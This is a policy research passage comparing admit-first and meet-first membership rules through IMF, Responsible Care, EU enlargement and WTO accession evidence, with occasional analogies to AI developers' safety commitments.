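About two-thirds of the countries in their first matched sample still had restrictions in the year before they signed. These countries are the closest Article VIII examples of members admitted before they comply, so the size of the effect is encouraging. But von Stein notes that the Fund generally refused to let a country accept Article VIII while it still had restrictions, so some of the fall in restrictions may have been a condition of entry rather than a result of joining. The comparison also stops one year after signing, too early to show whether the reforms lasted.

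Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, reanalysed the data with a model that made weaker assumptions about the unmeasured causes. They found that signing had an average effect of 5.9 points on the countries that signed, and that the effect stayed between 5 and 10 points for a decade. They estimated that signing would have had a larger effect, 10.5 points, on the countries that had not signed, and took this as evidence of screening because those countries would have had to change more.

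| Study | How it dealt with selection | Estimated fall in the probability of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison | Not at all | 50 points |
| Simmons | Controls for measured causes | 18 points, with a peak of 27 |
| von Stein | Model of the decision to sign | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matching | 18 points in the year of signing, 24 in the next |
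| Braumoeller and colleagues | Model of the decision to sign, with looser assumptions | 6 points, lasting about a decade |

The exchange settled that the countries that signed were already different from those that didn't, and that the raw gap between them greatly overstates the effect of signing. All four studies still found some effect. Although they used much the same data, their estimates of its size differ by a factor of about four, and they disagree about whether it lasts one year or ten.

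The timing in von Stein's study also matters for entry rules. If countries lifted restrictions to qualify, the requirement changed their behaviour before they joined, and a study that starts at entry would miss that effect.

### Responsible Care

The closest industrial test of admission without sanctions comes from American chemical makers. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. Its ten principles and six codes together listed more than 100 management practices.

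A company could join before it followed the codes. It assessed its own progress each year, with no outside check, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association expected continued progress, at whatever pace suited the company. It could revoke membership but had never expelled anyone for falling short, and antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association held thousands of meetings and forums a year, where leading companies could help or embarrass the laggards. Members therefore had the regular contact and peer pressure that the management school values, but not the penalties that the enforcement school thinks necessary.

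King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Their data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a government register to which plants must report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size in the same branch of the industry.

The companies that joined were larger, better known and dirtier than the rest. Dirty companies had the most to learn from the programme, but they also had the most to gain from looking like everyone else. King and Lenox called this a "smoke screen", because the public can't easily tell good and bad performers apart when both carry the same label.

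Members then cut their emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. It is therefore safer to conclude only that members improved no faster than non-members. Total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half across the industry, so a member could have wrongly credited the programme for a real improvement.

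Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables to deal with selection into Responsible Care. A company enrols all its plants together, so conditions at one plant can bring in the others. If regulators in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up its plant, for example, Dow may find it cheaper to join. That would enrol its Louisiana plant too, but the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to pollute less in Louisiana.

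One study found that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equalled nearly four years of reductions.

An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, shows how much the correction matters. Between 1990 and 2000, air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and by 2.6% at the others, so a simple comparison would have suggested that the programme worked. With the correction and a smaller sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no reduction on average, and an increase of 7–9% in a few versions of the analysis.

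The finding that members did not cut pollution faster is therefore better supported than the finding that membership made them pollute more. The instrument would also give misleading results if a cleaner process developed in New Jersey were cheap to copy in Louisiana.

The pattern was different for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined 2,963 plants over the same years and found that participation improved members' safety record. One plausible reason is that an explosion injures a company's own workers and damages its plant, whereas its neighbours suffer most of the harm from its emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the industry's losses from accidents at $3–5 billion a year.

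If that explanation is right, admission without sanctions can help where members already want the result but don't know how to achieve it. By analogy, AI developers might readily adopt shared advice on preventing the theft of their models, because theft would hurt them directly. They would have less reason of their own to pay for tests of harms to other people.

### After outside certification

When the Duke Chronicle reported the research in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, Responsible Care required every participant to obtain independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. According to a federal government report that King cites in the Tuck School of Business's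 *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his work with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise.

Both pollution studies end by 2001, when members still graded themselves, so they can't show whether certification later made members cleaner. Its effect would depend partly on whether anyone acted on the shortfalls auditors found.

King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another. Industry runs both, but a government regulator backs the institute. The institute twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a member and have no stake in protecting it. The nuclear case is weaker evidence than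 the chemical one because it rests on the researcher Joseph Rees's account of a small industry in which regulation had already reduced competition, and there were few non-members to compare with the members.

### Questions for the cases that follow

Too few companies have signed AI safety commitments for matching or selection models to be much use, and most older regimes offer less data than the chemical industry does. The same problems still apply, and three questions help to judge each case.

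To tell whether joining changed a member's behaviour, we need to estimate what it would have done outside. The best guides are its conduct in the years before entry and the conduct of similar candidates that stayed out. Early signatories among AI companies score higher on safety than other companies, but they may have been more careful before they signed. Similarly, studies of WTO entry have to separate the reforms countries made to get in from those they would have made anyway.

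Researchers could test whether Responsible Care changed its members' behaviour only because a government register recorded emissions from both members and non-members. When the only evidence is members' own reports, a good record may reflect careful reporting rather than a change in behaviour.

**Was there something left to lose after entry?** The answer depends on whether the other members could still withhold money, market access or a further stage of membership, and whether they had ever done so.

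## What happened when the EU admitted countries before their reforms were finished?

The European Union normally requires candidates to reform before they join. In 2007 it relaxed that rule for Bulgaria and Romania, which joined with serious problems in their courts, and in 2026 its members argued about relaxing it much further for Ukraine. The EU is a favourable place for an admit-first rule because it pays its poorer members large grants that it can withhold, and it has a court that can fine governments. The rule is likely to work less well in a regime that has neither.

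### The ordinary route to membership

EU leaders set the conditions for entry at a 1993 summit in Copenhagen. A candidate needs stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It also needs a market economy that can withstand competition inside the EU, and the ability to apply EU law. Every candidate must meet the same conditions and complete the same steps, according to the Council of the EU's *How EU enlargement works*.

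Negotiators now divide EU law into 35 chapters, on subjects such as food safety, public contracts and the courts. A candidate can negotiate how soon it will apply each part of the law, but not what the law contains. The existing members must agree unanimously to open and close each chapter, and every one of them must ratify the accession treaty, so each has dozens of chances to block the candidate. The EU also helps to pay for the reforms. From 2000 it offered the candidates of Central and Eastern Europe about €3 billion a year, and they stood to receive much more after joining.

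*Governance by Conditionality* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, 2004) uses case studies of these candidates to explain why they adopted EU rules. Governments might have weighed the reward against the political damage at home, been persuaded by EU officials that the rules were right, or copied rules that seemed to solve their own problems. The first explanation fitted best. Candidates adopted EU rules unevenly until the EU made a credible offer of membership and tied it to specific laws, and then they adopted them on a large scale. This partly addresses the selection effect, because the same countries behaved differently once the offer was credible.

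The offer of membership failed where the reforms threatened a government's hold on power. Slovakia's prime minister in the mid-1990s, Vladimír Mečiar, kept harassing the opposition after EU warnings. In 1997 the European Commission, the EU's executive, judged Slovakia the only applicant that failed the political conditions, and EU leaders left it out of the first round of talks. Exclusion did not change Mečiar's mind, but it gave his opponents an argument against him. Voters removed his government in 1998. Membership was still open to Slovakia, and the next government reformed quickly enough for the country to join with the other candidates in May 2004.

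### Bulgaria and Romania join with reforms outstanding

Bulgaria and Romania started further behind and missed the 2004 entry. They signed their accession treaty in April 2005, with entry planned for January 2007. After the signing, the most the EU could threaten was a one-year delay, which the treaty allowed if they fell badly short of the entry requirements. In September 2006 the Commission recommended admitting both on time, although it was still dissatisfied with their courts, their handling of corruption and, in Bulgaria, the fight against organised crime.

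To monitor the unfinished reforms, the Commission created the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM) in December 2006. It set four benchmarks for Romania and six for Bulgaria. Romania, for example, had to establish an agency to check officials' assets and conflicts of interest, and Bulgaria had to amend its constitution to remove doubts about the independence of its judges. The Commission reported on progress, at first every six months. The monitoring had no fixed end date and would last until both countries had met their benchmarks.

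The CVM had one penalty of its own. If Bulgaria or Romania fell short, the Commission could let courts elsewhere in the EU stop recognising that country's court judgments. The Commission could start such a measure only in the first three years after entry, and it never did. Both countries had votes, seats in the European Parliament and rights to EU funds from the first day, and they could not lose any of these because of a bad report.

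Romania's government soon tested the arrangement. Its justice minister, Monica Macovei, had led the reforms that persuaded the Commission to recommend entry. In April 2007, three months after Romania joined, the prime minister dropped her from the cabinet. The ruling coalition was breaking up, so EU membership was not the only reason, but he probably would not have risked it while the Commission was deciding on Romania's entry date.

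### What changed under monitoring

Romania nevertheless made progress against corruption for about a decade. Macovei had strengthened the National Anticorruption Directorate, a specialised prosecution office, before Romania joined the EU. In 2012 a court sent Adrian Năstase, prime minister from 2000 to 2004, to prison over illegal campaign funding. In 2015 the directorate sent more than 1,250 people to trial, including the sitting prime minister, Victor Ponta, whom a court later acquitted.

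In early 2017 a new government issued a decree that would have made abuse of office a crime only where it caused losses above 200,000 lei, about €45,000. Hundreds of thousands of people protested and the government withdrew it. In 2018 the government forced out the directorate's chief prosecutor, Laura Codruța Kövesi. The Commission had said in January 2017 that twelve more steps would be enough to end the monitoring. In November 2018 it added eight more, because Romania had moved backwards.

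Bulgaria changed more on paper than in practice. It amended its constitution and passed new laws on judges and criminal procedure, but reports repeatedly found that cases against senior officials rarely ended in a final conviction. The Commission decided in 2019 that Bulgaria had done enough. Less than a year later, crowds in Sofia began months of protests against corruption, demanding that the prime minister and the chief prosecutor resign. The Commission reached the same conclusion about Romania in 2022 and closed the CVM for both countries in September 2023, more than sixteen years after they had joined.

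Lacatus and Sedelmeier (2020), in *Does monitoring without enforcement make a difference?*, compared Romania and Bulgaria and found that monitoring had achieved more in Romania, although neither country faced much of a penalty. The most likely reason is that Romania entered with a strong anti-corruption office already running. The Commission could then use its reports to defend an existing institution, and Romanian voters came out to defend it too. In Bulgaria, the Commission was asking a reluctant government to build one. If this is right, the best results of the admit-first period owe a good deal to institutions built during the meet-first period.

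Bulgaria and Romania might have reformed more if the EU had made them wait longer. The nearest comparison is Croatia, the next country to join. After its experience with Bulgaria and Romania, the EU demanded evidence that Croatia's courts worked before it would close the accession talks. In December 2010, six months before the talks closed, Austrian police arrested the former Croatian prime minister Ivo Sanader on a Croatian warrant for corruption. Croatia joined in July 2013 without a Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM).

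Scores on Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, where 100 is the cleanest, are a reason for caution about how much any of this achieved. The series starts in 2012 because the organisation changed its method that year.

| Country | Joined | State of its reforms at entry | Score in 2012 | Score in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 2007 | Unfinished, with monitoring afterwards | 41 | 45 |
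| Romania | 2007 | Unfinished, with monitoring afterwards | 44 | 46 |
| Croatia | 2013 | Judged complete after stricter checks | 46 | 50 |
| Hungary | 2004 | Judged complete | 55 | 42 |
| Denmark | 1973 | Joined before the Copenhagen conditions | 90 | 90 |

The index measures the opinions of experts and business people, and small changes mean little. Bulgaria and Romania neither declined nor caught up after entry. Croatia, which faced stricter entry conditions, did not improve visibly faster after joining, though the scores do not reflect any changes it made before 2012. The largest change by far was the fall in Hungary's score.

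### Frozen money and the wait for Schengen

The EU had two other ways to put pressure on Bulgaria and Romania, both outside the CVM. The first was withholding funds. In 2008 the Commission suspended about €500 million meant for Bulgaria because of fraud and poor management. As payments began to stop that spring, Bulgaria's government appointed a deputy prime minister to oversee EU funds. In November the Commission permanently cancelled €220 million of the suspended money. The loss was painful but small next to the nearly €7 billion in regional funds that the EU had set aside for Bulgaria for 2007–2013. The EU was also punishing the misuse of grants, which is easier to prove than a weak judiciary.

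The second was the Schengen area, whose members have abolished routine checks at their shared borders. New EU members join it later, by unanimous vote. By 2011 Bulgaria and Romania had met the technical requirements, which concern border guards, visas and police data, but the Netherlands and Finland blocked them, citing corruption and the Commission's reports. This made Schengen entry a reward for progress under the CVM, which had lacked one.

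EU pressure on a country admitted before its reforms were finished worked at least once. In the summer of 2012, Romanian Prime Minister Victor Ponta's government tried to remove the country's president and, in the process, curbed the Constitutional Court's powers by decree. The president of the European Commission gave Ponta a list of eleven demands, and he accepted them. The court kept its powers and ruled that too few people had voted in the referendum on removing the president, so he returned to office. Sedelmeier (2014), in *Anchoring Democracy from Above?*, compared this episode with Hungary's treatment of its courts in the same years and found that EU pressure had more effect in Romania. At the time, Romania was still waiting to join the Schengen area, which Hungary had joined in December 2007.

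Schengen membership lost its force as a reward because it never seemed to arrive. Bulgaria satisfied the Commission in 2019 and still had to wait. In December 2022 Austria vetoed both Bulgaria and Romania over irregular migration rather than courts. They entered by air and sea in March 2024 and by land in January 2025. When a benefit is held back for one reason and then for another, it stops being an incentive, because the member can no longer tell which reform would earn it. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier had made credibility central to conditionality, and that applies to the promise of a reward as well as the threat to withhold it.

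### Did countries that reformed first stay reformed?

Defenders of the meet-first rule can point to the countries that joined in 2004. *After Conditionality* (Sedelmeier, 2008) examined the legal cases that the Commission opens when a member breaks EU law or fails to write it into national law. Over the first four years, almost all the new members from Central and Eastern Europe had better records than almost all the old ones, even though they had good reason to relax once inside and many observers expected them to.

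The EU's court cannot explain this, because old and new members were both subject to it. Sedelmeier suggested that the habits and administrative systems built for entry had remained in place afterward. Ministries that had spent years copying EU law into national law on a deadline kept doing so. Newcomers may also have been more sensitive to public criticism by the Commission.

The measure counts only the failures that the Commission notices and pursues, and the Commission is best at noticing missing laws. *Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?* (Falkner and Treib, 2008) examined EU labour rules in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia and found a "world of dead letters", in which parliaments passed the required laws but inspectors and courts did little to apply them. Ireland and Italy, both much older members, belonged in the same group. The meet-first rule seems to have been more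 reliable at getting laws passed than at getting them applied, and Bulgaria had the same problem under the CVM.

Hungary is the harder case because it was a front-runner for membership in the 1990s and clearly met the Copenhagen conditions. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution alone. Fidesz wrote a new constitution, put allies on the Constitutional Court and a new media authority, and lowered the retirement age of judges from 70 to 62, which emptied many senior posts at once. The EU's court ruled in 2012 that the retirement rule was age discrimination. Hungary changed the rule, but by then new judges held many of the posts.

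The EU's main penalty for such conduct is suspending a member's voting rights under Article 7 of its founding treaty. All the other members must first agree that the breach is serious. The European Parliament began the procedure against Hungary in 2018. Poland, whose government was in a similar dispute over its own courts, promised for years to block any sanction, and the members never reached a vote. A candidate with Hungary's record in 2018 would not have been admitted, but as a member Hungary kept its vote and used it to veto decisions on other matters.

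An entry test can only show what a country is like when it joins. Hungary's backsliding began six years later under a different government, and no check in 2004 could have caught it. This case supports keeping some leverage over every member, however it was admitted. It is weak evidence against testing candidates first, since Hungary would probably not have behaved better if the EU had admitted it with less preparation.

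### Withholding money from members

In 2020 the EU adopted a regulation that created a penalty without requiring unanimity. A qualified majority of member states (roughly 55% of them, with 65% of the population) could now suspend a country's EU funds where failures in the rule of law put the EU's budget at risk. In December 2022 they suspended €6.3 billion of regional funds for Hungary. The Commission was withholding larger sums under other rules, including Hungary's share of the EU's pandemic recovery fund, until Hungary made its courts more independent.

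Hungary made some changes in response. It set up an authority to watch for fraud, and in 2023 it gave more power to an independent council of judges. That December, the Commission announced the release of about €10.2 billion, a day before an EU summit. Orbán had threatened to veto membership talks with Ukraine, but at the summit he left the room so that the other leaders could approve them. The Commission maintained that Hungary had earned the money. Many members of the European Parliament thought the EU had paid Hungary not to use its veto, and the Parliament took the Commission to court. Unlike a candidate, a member can use its own vote as leverage.

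The reforms stopped there. Around €20 billion remained frozen, and at the end of 2024 Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion of it because a deadline had passed. Orbán stayed in office until he lost the April 2026 election to a movement led by Péter Magyar, who had campaigned on recovering the money. The economy and corruption also influenced voters, so nobody can tell how much the frozen funds contributed to his defeat.

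Poland followed a similar course. In 2022, facing daily fines and the loss of recovery money, its government abolished a disputed disciplinary chamber for judges but left most of its other changes in place. Voters replaced that government in October 2023. In February 2024 the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion, largely because of the new government's plan, before most of the promised laws had been passed. In both countries, as in Slovakia in 1998, the larger change came only after an election. Financial pressure won specific concessions from governments that did not want to reform and probably helped their opponents, but it did not persuade those governments to support reform.

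### The "reversed" membership idea

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave the EU a reason to admit countries faster than its procedure allowed. Montenegro, the most advanced candidate, had been negotiating since June 2012. In early 2026, during US-brokered peace talks, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy asked for Ukraine's entry to be set for 2027. He argued that without a date in the peace deal, Russia would do everything to block Ukraine's entry. A path into the EU might also help Ukrainians accept painful territorial concessions in a referendum.

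EU leaders considered it impossible for Ukraine to join in 2027 under the existing rules, but several diplomats thought that refusing any date would be politically untenable, Jones reported for Euronews in *Ukraine's call to join EU in 2027 forces major re-think of enlargement*. The Commission responded by proposing to make Ukraine a member in name straight away, without voting rights, farm subsidies or regional funds. Ukraine would gain these gradually as it completed its reforms. One official told Jones that up to seven other candidates could receive the same status.

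The argument for the idea was about time. Marta Kos, the commissioner for enlargement, said that the ordinary process needed stability and gradual reform, while outside powers were making every step politically harder. But she also said that "full membership comes only after full reforms". On that reading, the Commission was proposing to admit countries in stages and call them members from the first stage.

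The Commission never formally proposed "reversed" membership for Ukraine, and at a dinner on 4 March 2026 the member states' ambassadors made clear that they would not support it. *EU countries rebuff 'reversed' membership for Ukraine, call for credible options* (Liboreiro and de la Baume) reports that diplomats said the change would damage the credibility of the accession process. One complained that the Commission had created an "illusion" that enlargement could be purely political rather than a matter of merit. Governments also refused to let Washington or Moscow set the pace. Legally, even a member without votes would also have needed an accession treaty ratified by all 27 members, and Hungary was then blocking every step of Ukraine's talks.

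The reversed model would have avoided the main mistake of 2007, because the EU would have withheld the votes and most of the money. But it had two weaknesses. Ukraine would have received what it wanted most, a permanent place in the EU, before finishing its reforms. Each later step would also have depended on the other members keeping their word, and Schengen had shown that one government could easily delay a step for its own reasons. These are inferences from earlier cases, because no country has ever joined the EU this way.

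An episode from the summer of 2025 supports the ambassadors' caution. While Ukraine was still a candidate, its government backed a law that weakened the independence of two anti-corruption agencies, but reversed course within days after street protests and a sharp rebuke from the Commission. Romania was already an EU member in 2017 when its government faced far larger protests and withdrew its decree, but the government removed the chief prosecutor a year later.

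### Gradual integration and longer safeguards

France and Germany proposed in the spring that candidates instead remain outside, with some form of associate status, and receive tangible benefits earlier as they progressed. EU leaders agreed in June to discuss enlargement on 15 October, and officials saw "some appetite" for the Franco-German ideas, according to The New Union Post's *EU enlargement and reforms to feature at the next European Council* (2026). If reform stalls, an associate stays an associate without the EU having to act, whereas under reversed membership the EU has to keep refusing rights to a state that is already a nominal member.

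Also in June, with Orbán out of office, Ukraine and Moldova began a new round of formal membership talks after a two-year stall. In return, five founding members (Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg) proposed temporary limits on some of the voting rights of future members and a new monitoring mechanism. Fakti's *Five EU countries propose safeguards for future euro bloc members* (2026) describes their joint document, based on a Reuters report. The five feared that a newcomer might change governments and start blocking common decisions, as Hungary had.

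In an August speech in Zagreb, Kos said more bluntly that the EU must not let in "Trojan horses", "not in 10 or 20 years from now". Bertuzzi (2026), in *Kos sets out new path for EU enlargement*, reported that she also wanted to drop the "all or nothing" logic of enlargement and build on early benefits such as access to the EU's shared payments system and energy grid. Montenegro's ambassador to the EU told Bertuzzi that Montenegro could accept safeguards if the EU applied objective criteria case by case.

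The Commission published its long-delayed reviews on 6 October 2026 and proposed an "institutional safeguard" for future accession treaties. If a newcomer stopped respecting the EU's values during its first 15 years of membership, the other members could suspend its voting rights in the Council, where national ministers adopt EU laws, according to Reuters' *EU Commission floats safeguards against democratic backsliding by new members* (2026). The Commission could also freeze EU funds. Candidates would join individual EU programmes early, in areas such as energy, transport and defence, if they met each programme's criteria and aligned with the EU's overall strategic direction.

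The Commission added limits for Ukraine on farm subsidies and on market access for sensitive agricultural products. The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026) also reported a proposal to let a qualified majority approve the intermediate steps in accession talks. A single government could then no longer block a candidate partway through the talks, as Hungary had done to Ukraine, but admission itself would still need every member government's consent.

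| Arrangement | What the country has at the start | What the EU can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria and Romania, 2007 | Full vote, seats and funds | Recognition of court judgments for three years; Schengen; misused grants |
| Reversed membership, rejected March 2026 | The title of member | Votes, farm subsidies, regional funds |
| Gradual integration | Access to some programmes as a candidate | Membership itself |
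| October 2026 safeguards | Full membership after reforms | Votes and funds for 15 years |

The options in the last two rows are compatible, and the Commission wants both. Together they would offer graduated rewards before entry and a usable penalty after it. The October plan therefore keeps the meet-first rule but strengthens enforcement after entry, where Hungary showed the rule was weak.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU may treat new members this way. Spieker (2026), in *Preparing for a Wider (But More Unequal) Union*, argued that the safeguard amounts to a version of Article 7 for new members, with a broader scope and lower thresholds, and that it violates the equality of member states and of their citizens. Díez Sánchez (2026), in *Wider Always Meant Unequal*, replied that every enlargement has left lasting inequalities between older and newer members, and that the EU's court has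 endorsed some of them. These precedents help the Commission, but the earlier inequalities included waits for money, jobs or open borders, and taking away a member's vote is a larger step.

Candidates fear that older members will use the clause for political pressure, which is reasonable given what Austria did with Schengen. The plan also has a gap, because the clause would bind Montenegro for 15 years but leave Hungary and every other existing member under the old Article 7. A safeguard that covered all members would answer Spieker's objection and also apply to a future government like Orbán's, but existing members would have to vote for a penalty that could be used against them.

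The reviews are not legally binding. In late October the member states began to discuss the clauses, and the Commission circulated draft legal wording. The candidates will have no say over the wording, Euronews reported on 10 November in *EU candidates will not have a say on anti-Orbán safeguards* (2026). Montenegro, whose treaty is the most urgent, hopes to join in 2028.

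## Did countries that entered the WTO on easy terms reform as much as those that had to earn entry?

The EU has admitted only a couple of countries with major reforms outstanding, so it is hard to generalise from its experience. The world trade system allows a larger comparison because for decades it had two ways in. Some members joined by sending a letter, while others spent more than ten years changing their laws first. The system began in the late 1940s, when 23 governments founded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) to limit tariffs, the taxes they charged on one another's goods. The World Trade Organization (WTO) succeeded it in 1995, with new rules on services and patents and much stronger dispute settlement. Bagwell, Bown and Staiger (2016) record that over nearly seventy years the membership grew to 161 economies and the average tariff on industrial goods fell below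 4%.

### Sponsored and negotiated entry

Under Article XXVI:5(c) of the GATT, a newly independent colony became a full member if its former ruler declared that it controlled its own trade policy. Nobody reviewed its policies first, and existing members could not demand reforms because they could not block its entry. More than 60 countries and territories, most of them African, joined by notification under Article XXVI, according to *Committing to Grow* (Brotto, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024). Eighteen did so between 1990 and 1994. Tang and Wei (2008), in *The Value of Making Commitments Externally*, suspected that many hurried in to avoid the tougher procedure that was coming.

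Since 1995 every newcomer has had to negotiate entry under Article XII of the WTO's founding agreement, which leaves the terms to the members. The candidate describes its trade laws in a long memorandum. A working party of interested members then sends written questions, the candidate answers them, and the two sides meet, repeating the process until the members are satisfied. The average wait from application to entry is 9.3 years, and Russia's working party met 31 times.

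Members' questions can lead an applicant to change its laws. In Comoros, a state company had a monopoly on importing rice. After members repeatedly asked about it, the government ended the monopoly by decree in June 2023, and the country joined the next year.

Cambodia and Algeria were the only eligible countries that did not use sponsorship, because they were reluctant to ask France for it. The World Bank note *WTO Accession* (2005) records that Cambodia joined in October 2004, almost ten years after it applied. Algeria applied in 1987 and was still not a member in 2024.

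Existing members also use the accession process for their own ends. The economist Kent Jones found that waits grew longer as more countries joined, which suggests that members were learning to bargain for more. According to *Strategic delaying and concessions extraction in accession negotiations*, members whose own trade is at stake join a candidate's working party to delay its entry or extract concessions. A meet-first rule therefore lets members demand more than the rules require. AI developers inside a regime could similarly use an entry test to keep out a competitor.

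Sponsorship was not quite an admit-first rule, because the GATT required little of developing countries even after entry. Many kept very high tariffs for decades without breaking any promise. The WTO's rules on patents and copyright are closer to an admit-first rule. They took effect in 1995 for countries already inside, but gave the poorest members until 2006 to comply. Members have since extended that deadline three times, most recently to 2034. The delay may be good policy, since strict patents can make medicines more expensive, but it shows the risk of letting members vote to prolong a transition period.

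### Trade and growth after entry

Allee and Scalera (2012), in *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations*, used data on all countries from 1950 to 2006 and sorted members into those that joined early, those that joined automatically (mainly former colonies), and those that went through a rigorous procedure. Their measures of rigour, listed in *Description of Variables in the Dataset* (2012), include how long the talks lasted, how many questions the candidate faced, how many paragraphs of commitments it accepted, and how far its average tariff fell between application and the year after entry.

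Countries that opened their markets most in order to join had the largest increases in trade, especially in the first years after entry. Countries that did little or nothing to join gained no trade from membership. The pattern held when Allee and Scalera changed the period, the statistical method and the control variables. Tang and Wei cite a related estimate that developing countries that joined under the tougher rules traded about 30% more than older developing members.

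Tang and Wei studied economic growth instead. They compared countries that joined between 1990 and 2001 with developing countries that did not, using data from 1981 to 2003 and a form of difference-in-differences. They then separated sponsored entrants from those that had negotiated entry.

| | Negotiated entry | Sponsored entry |
|---|---|---|
| Grew faster after entry than before | 18 of 25 countries | 8 of 17 countries |
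| Invested a larger share of output after entry | 13 of 22 | 6 of 16 |
| Rise in the investment share, third year after entry | 18% | 3%, not statistically significant |

Two years after entry, sponsored countries were growing 0.8 percentage points faster than before, a difference Tang and Wei could not distinguish from zero. Countries that negotiated grew faster for about five years and ended up with economies about 20% larger than they would otherwise have had. Among the 15 countries that joined after 1995, those that made more commitments generally gained more, and the benefit was strongest where courts and regulation were weak. That last result comes from comparing groups of four to six countries, so it is fragile.

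Both studies measure the expected effects of reform, so they do not show how much countries reformed. Tang and Wei wanted data on which commitments each country had kept, but found none that were suitable. After talking to WTO staff, they concluded that the organisation's regular reviews of members' trade policies clarify those policies but do not check them against the commitments made at entry. They instead counted the commitments each country had made. The median was 27, and China made 147.

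### Could something else explain the gap?

Governments already determined to reform may be the ones willing to endure a long negotiation. Tang and Wei tested for this selection effect by comparing growth around application with growth around entry. If prior commitment to reform were the whole explanation, growth should rise around application but not again at entry. Growth rose for two to four years after application, faded, and rose again as entry approached. They also modelled the decision to join, much as von Stein had for the IMF, and found no significant sign of selection bias, although a test on so few entrants could easily miss it.

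The end of communism could also explain the faster growth, since 14 of the 25 countries that negotiated were former communist economies or, like China and Mongolia, were moving away from central planning. Tang and Wei replied that these countries joined on average 8.7 years after their political change, when the first rebound should have passed. Countries without this history also grew faster for the first two years after joining, though the effect was smaller. But many of the ex-communist states were signing agreements with the EU in the same period, and Tang and Wei conceded that they could not easily separate the effects of those agreements from those of joining the WTO.

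Bargaining power also complicates the comparison. *Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others* shows that members demand more from entrants whose markets are worth more. Those countries might have traded more anyway. *Joining the Club*, by Davis and Wilf, argues that political ties explain which countries join better than gains from trade do. Former colonies may have gained little from formal entry because many already had GATT rights through their colonial rulers. A study that counts them as outsiders until formal entry would miss their earlier gains.

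Brotto and colleagues use a longer series and provide the most useful check on timing. The table shows average yearly growth in income per person in the five years before and after each event.

| Route of entry | Before applying | After applying | Before joining | After joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated with the WTO, 1995–2019 (32 economies) | −2.0% | 3.1% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Sponsored into the GATT, 1957–1995 (57) | 2.1% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
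| Negotiated with the GATT, 1950–1994 (33) | 2.2% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 2.3% |

After joining, yearly growth rose by about 0.7 points both in sponsored countries and in those that negotiated entry to the WTO. The large difference between the groups came earlier, after they applied. Growth rose by 5 points in the WTO candidates while they were answering questions and rewriting laws. Part of that rise was surely recovery, since their economies had been shrinking. Brotto and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the reforms by tracking what share of the working party's questions each candidate had answered by each year. On that measure, the negotiations added about 1.5 points to yearly growth, less than a third of the rise. When the researchers controlled for other influences, the WTO entrants were the only group still doing better several years after joining.

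The evidence therefore favours requiring candidates to reform before entry, and suggests that most of the change comes while they wait, as von Stein found for the IMF. It is weaker evidence against admitting candidates first and setting firm deadlines for reform, because the sponsored countries had no such deadlines.

### China's entry

China made some reforms before it joined the WTO and committed to others by set dates afterward. It applied to rejoin the GATT in 1986 and entered the WTO on 11 December 2001. In the last two years of talks, its legislature dropped rules that made foreign investors export their output or buy local parts, and it strengthened its patent, trademark and copyright laws. After entry, China had three years to let any company import and export, until 2005 to remove its remaining import quotas, and until the end of 2006 to let foreign banks do ordinary business in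 Chinese currency.

Other members also wrote special protections into China's entry terms. For twelve years, any member could restrict imports of a Chinese product if a surge in them disrupted its own market. Disruption was easier to prove than the "serious injury" that WTO rules normally require, and the restriction could apply to China alone. President George W. Bush refused to use this safeguard in every case that reached him. Barack Obama used it in 2009 to put a 35% tariff on Chinese tyres, and China lost its legal challenge.

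The safeguard protected competitors but gave China no reason to keep its promises, because members could invoke it whether or not China had broken a rule. An AI regime might similarly let members limit what they share with a newcomer. Unless those limits depended on the newcomer's safety record, they would reduce the damage without encouraging the newcomer to improve.

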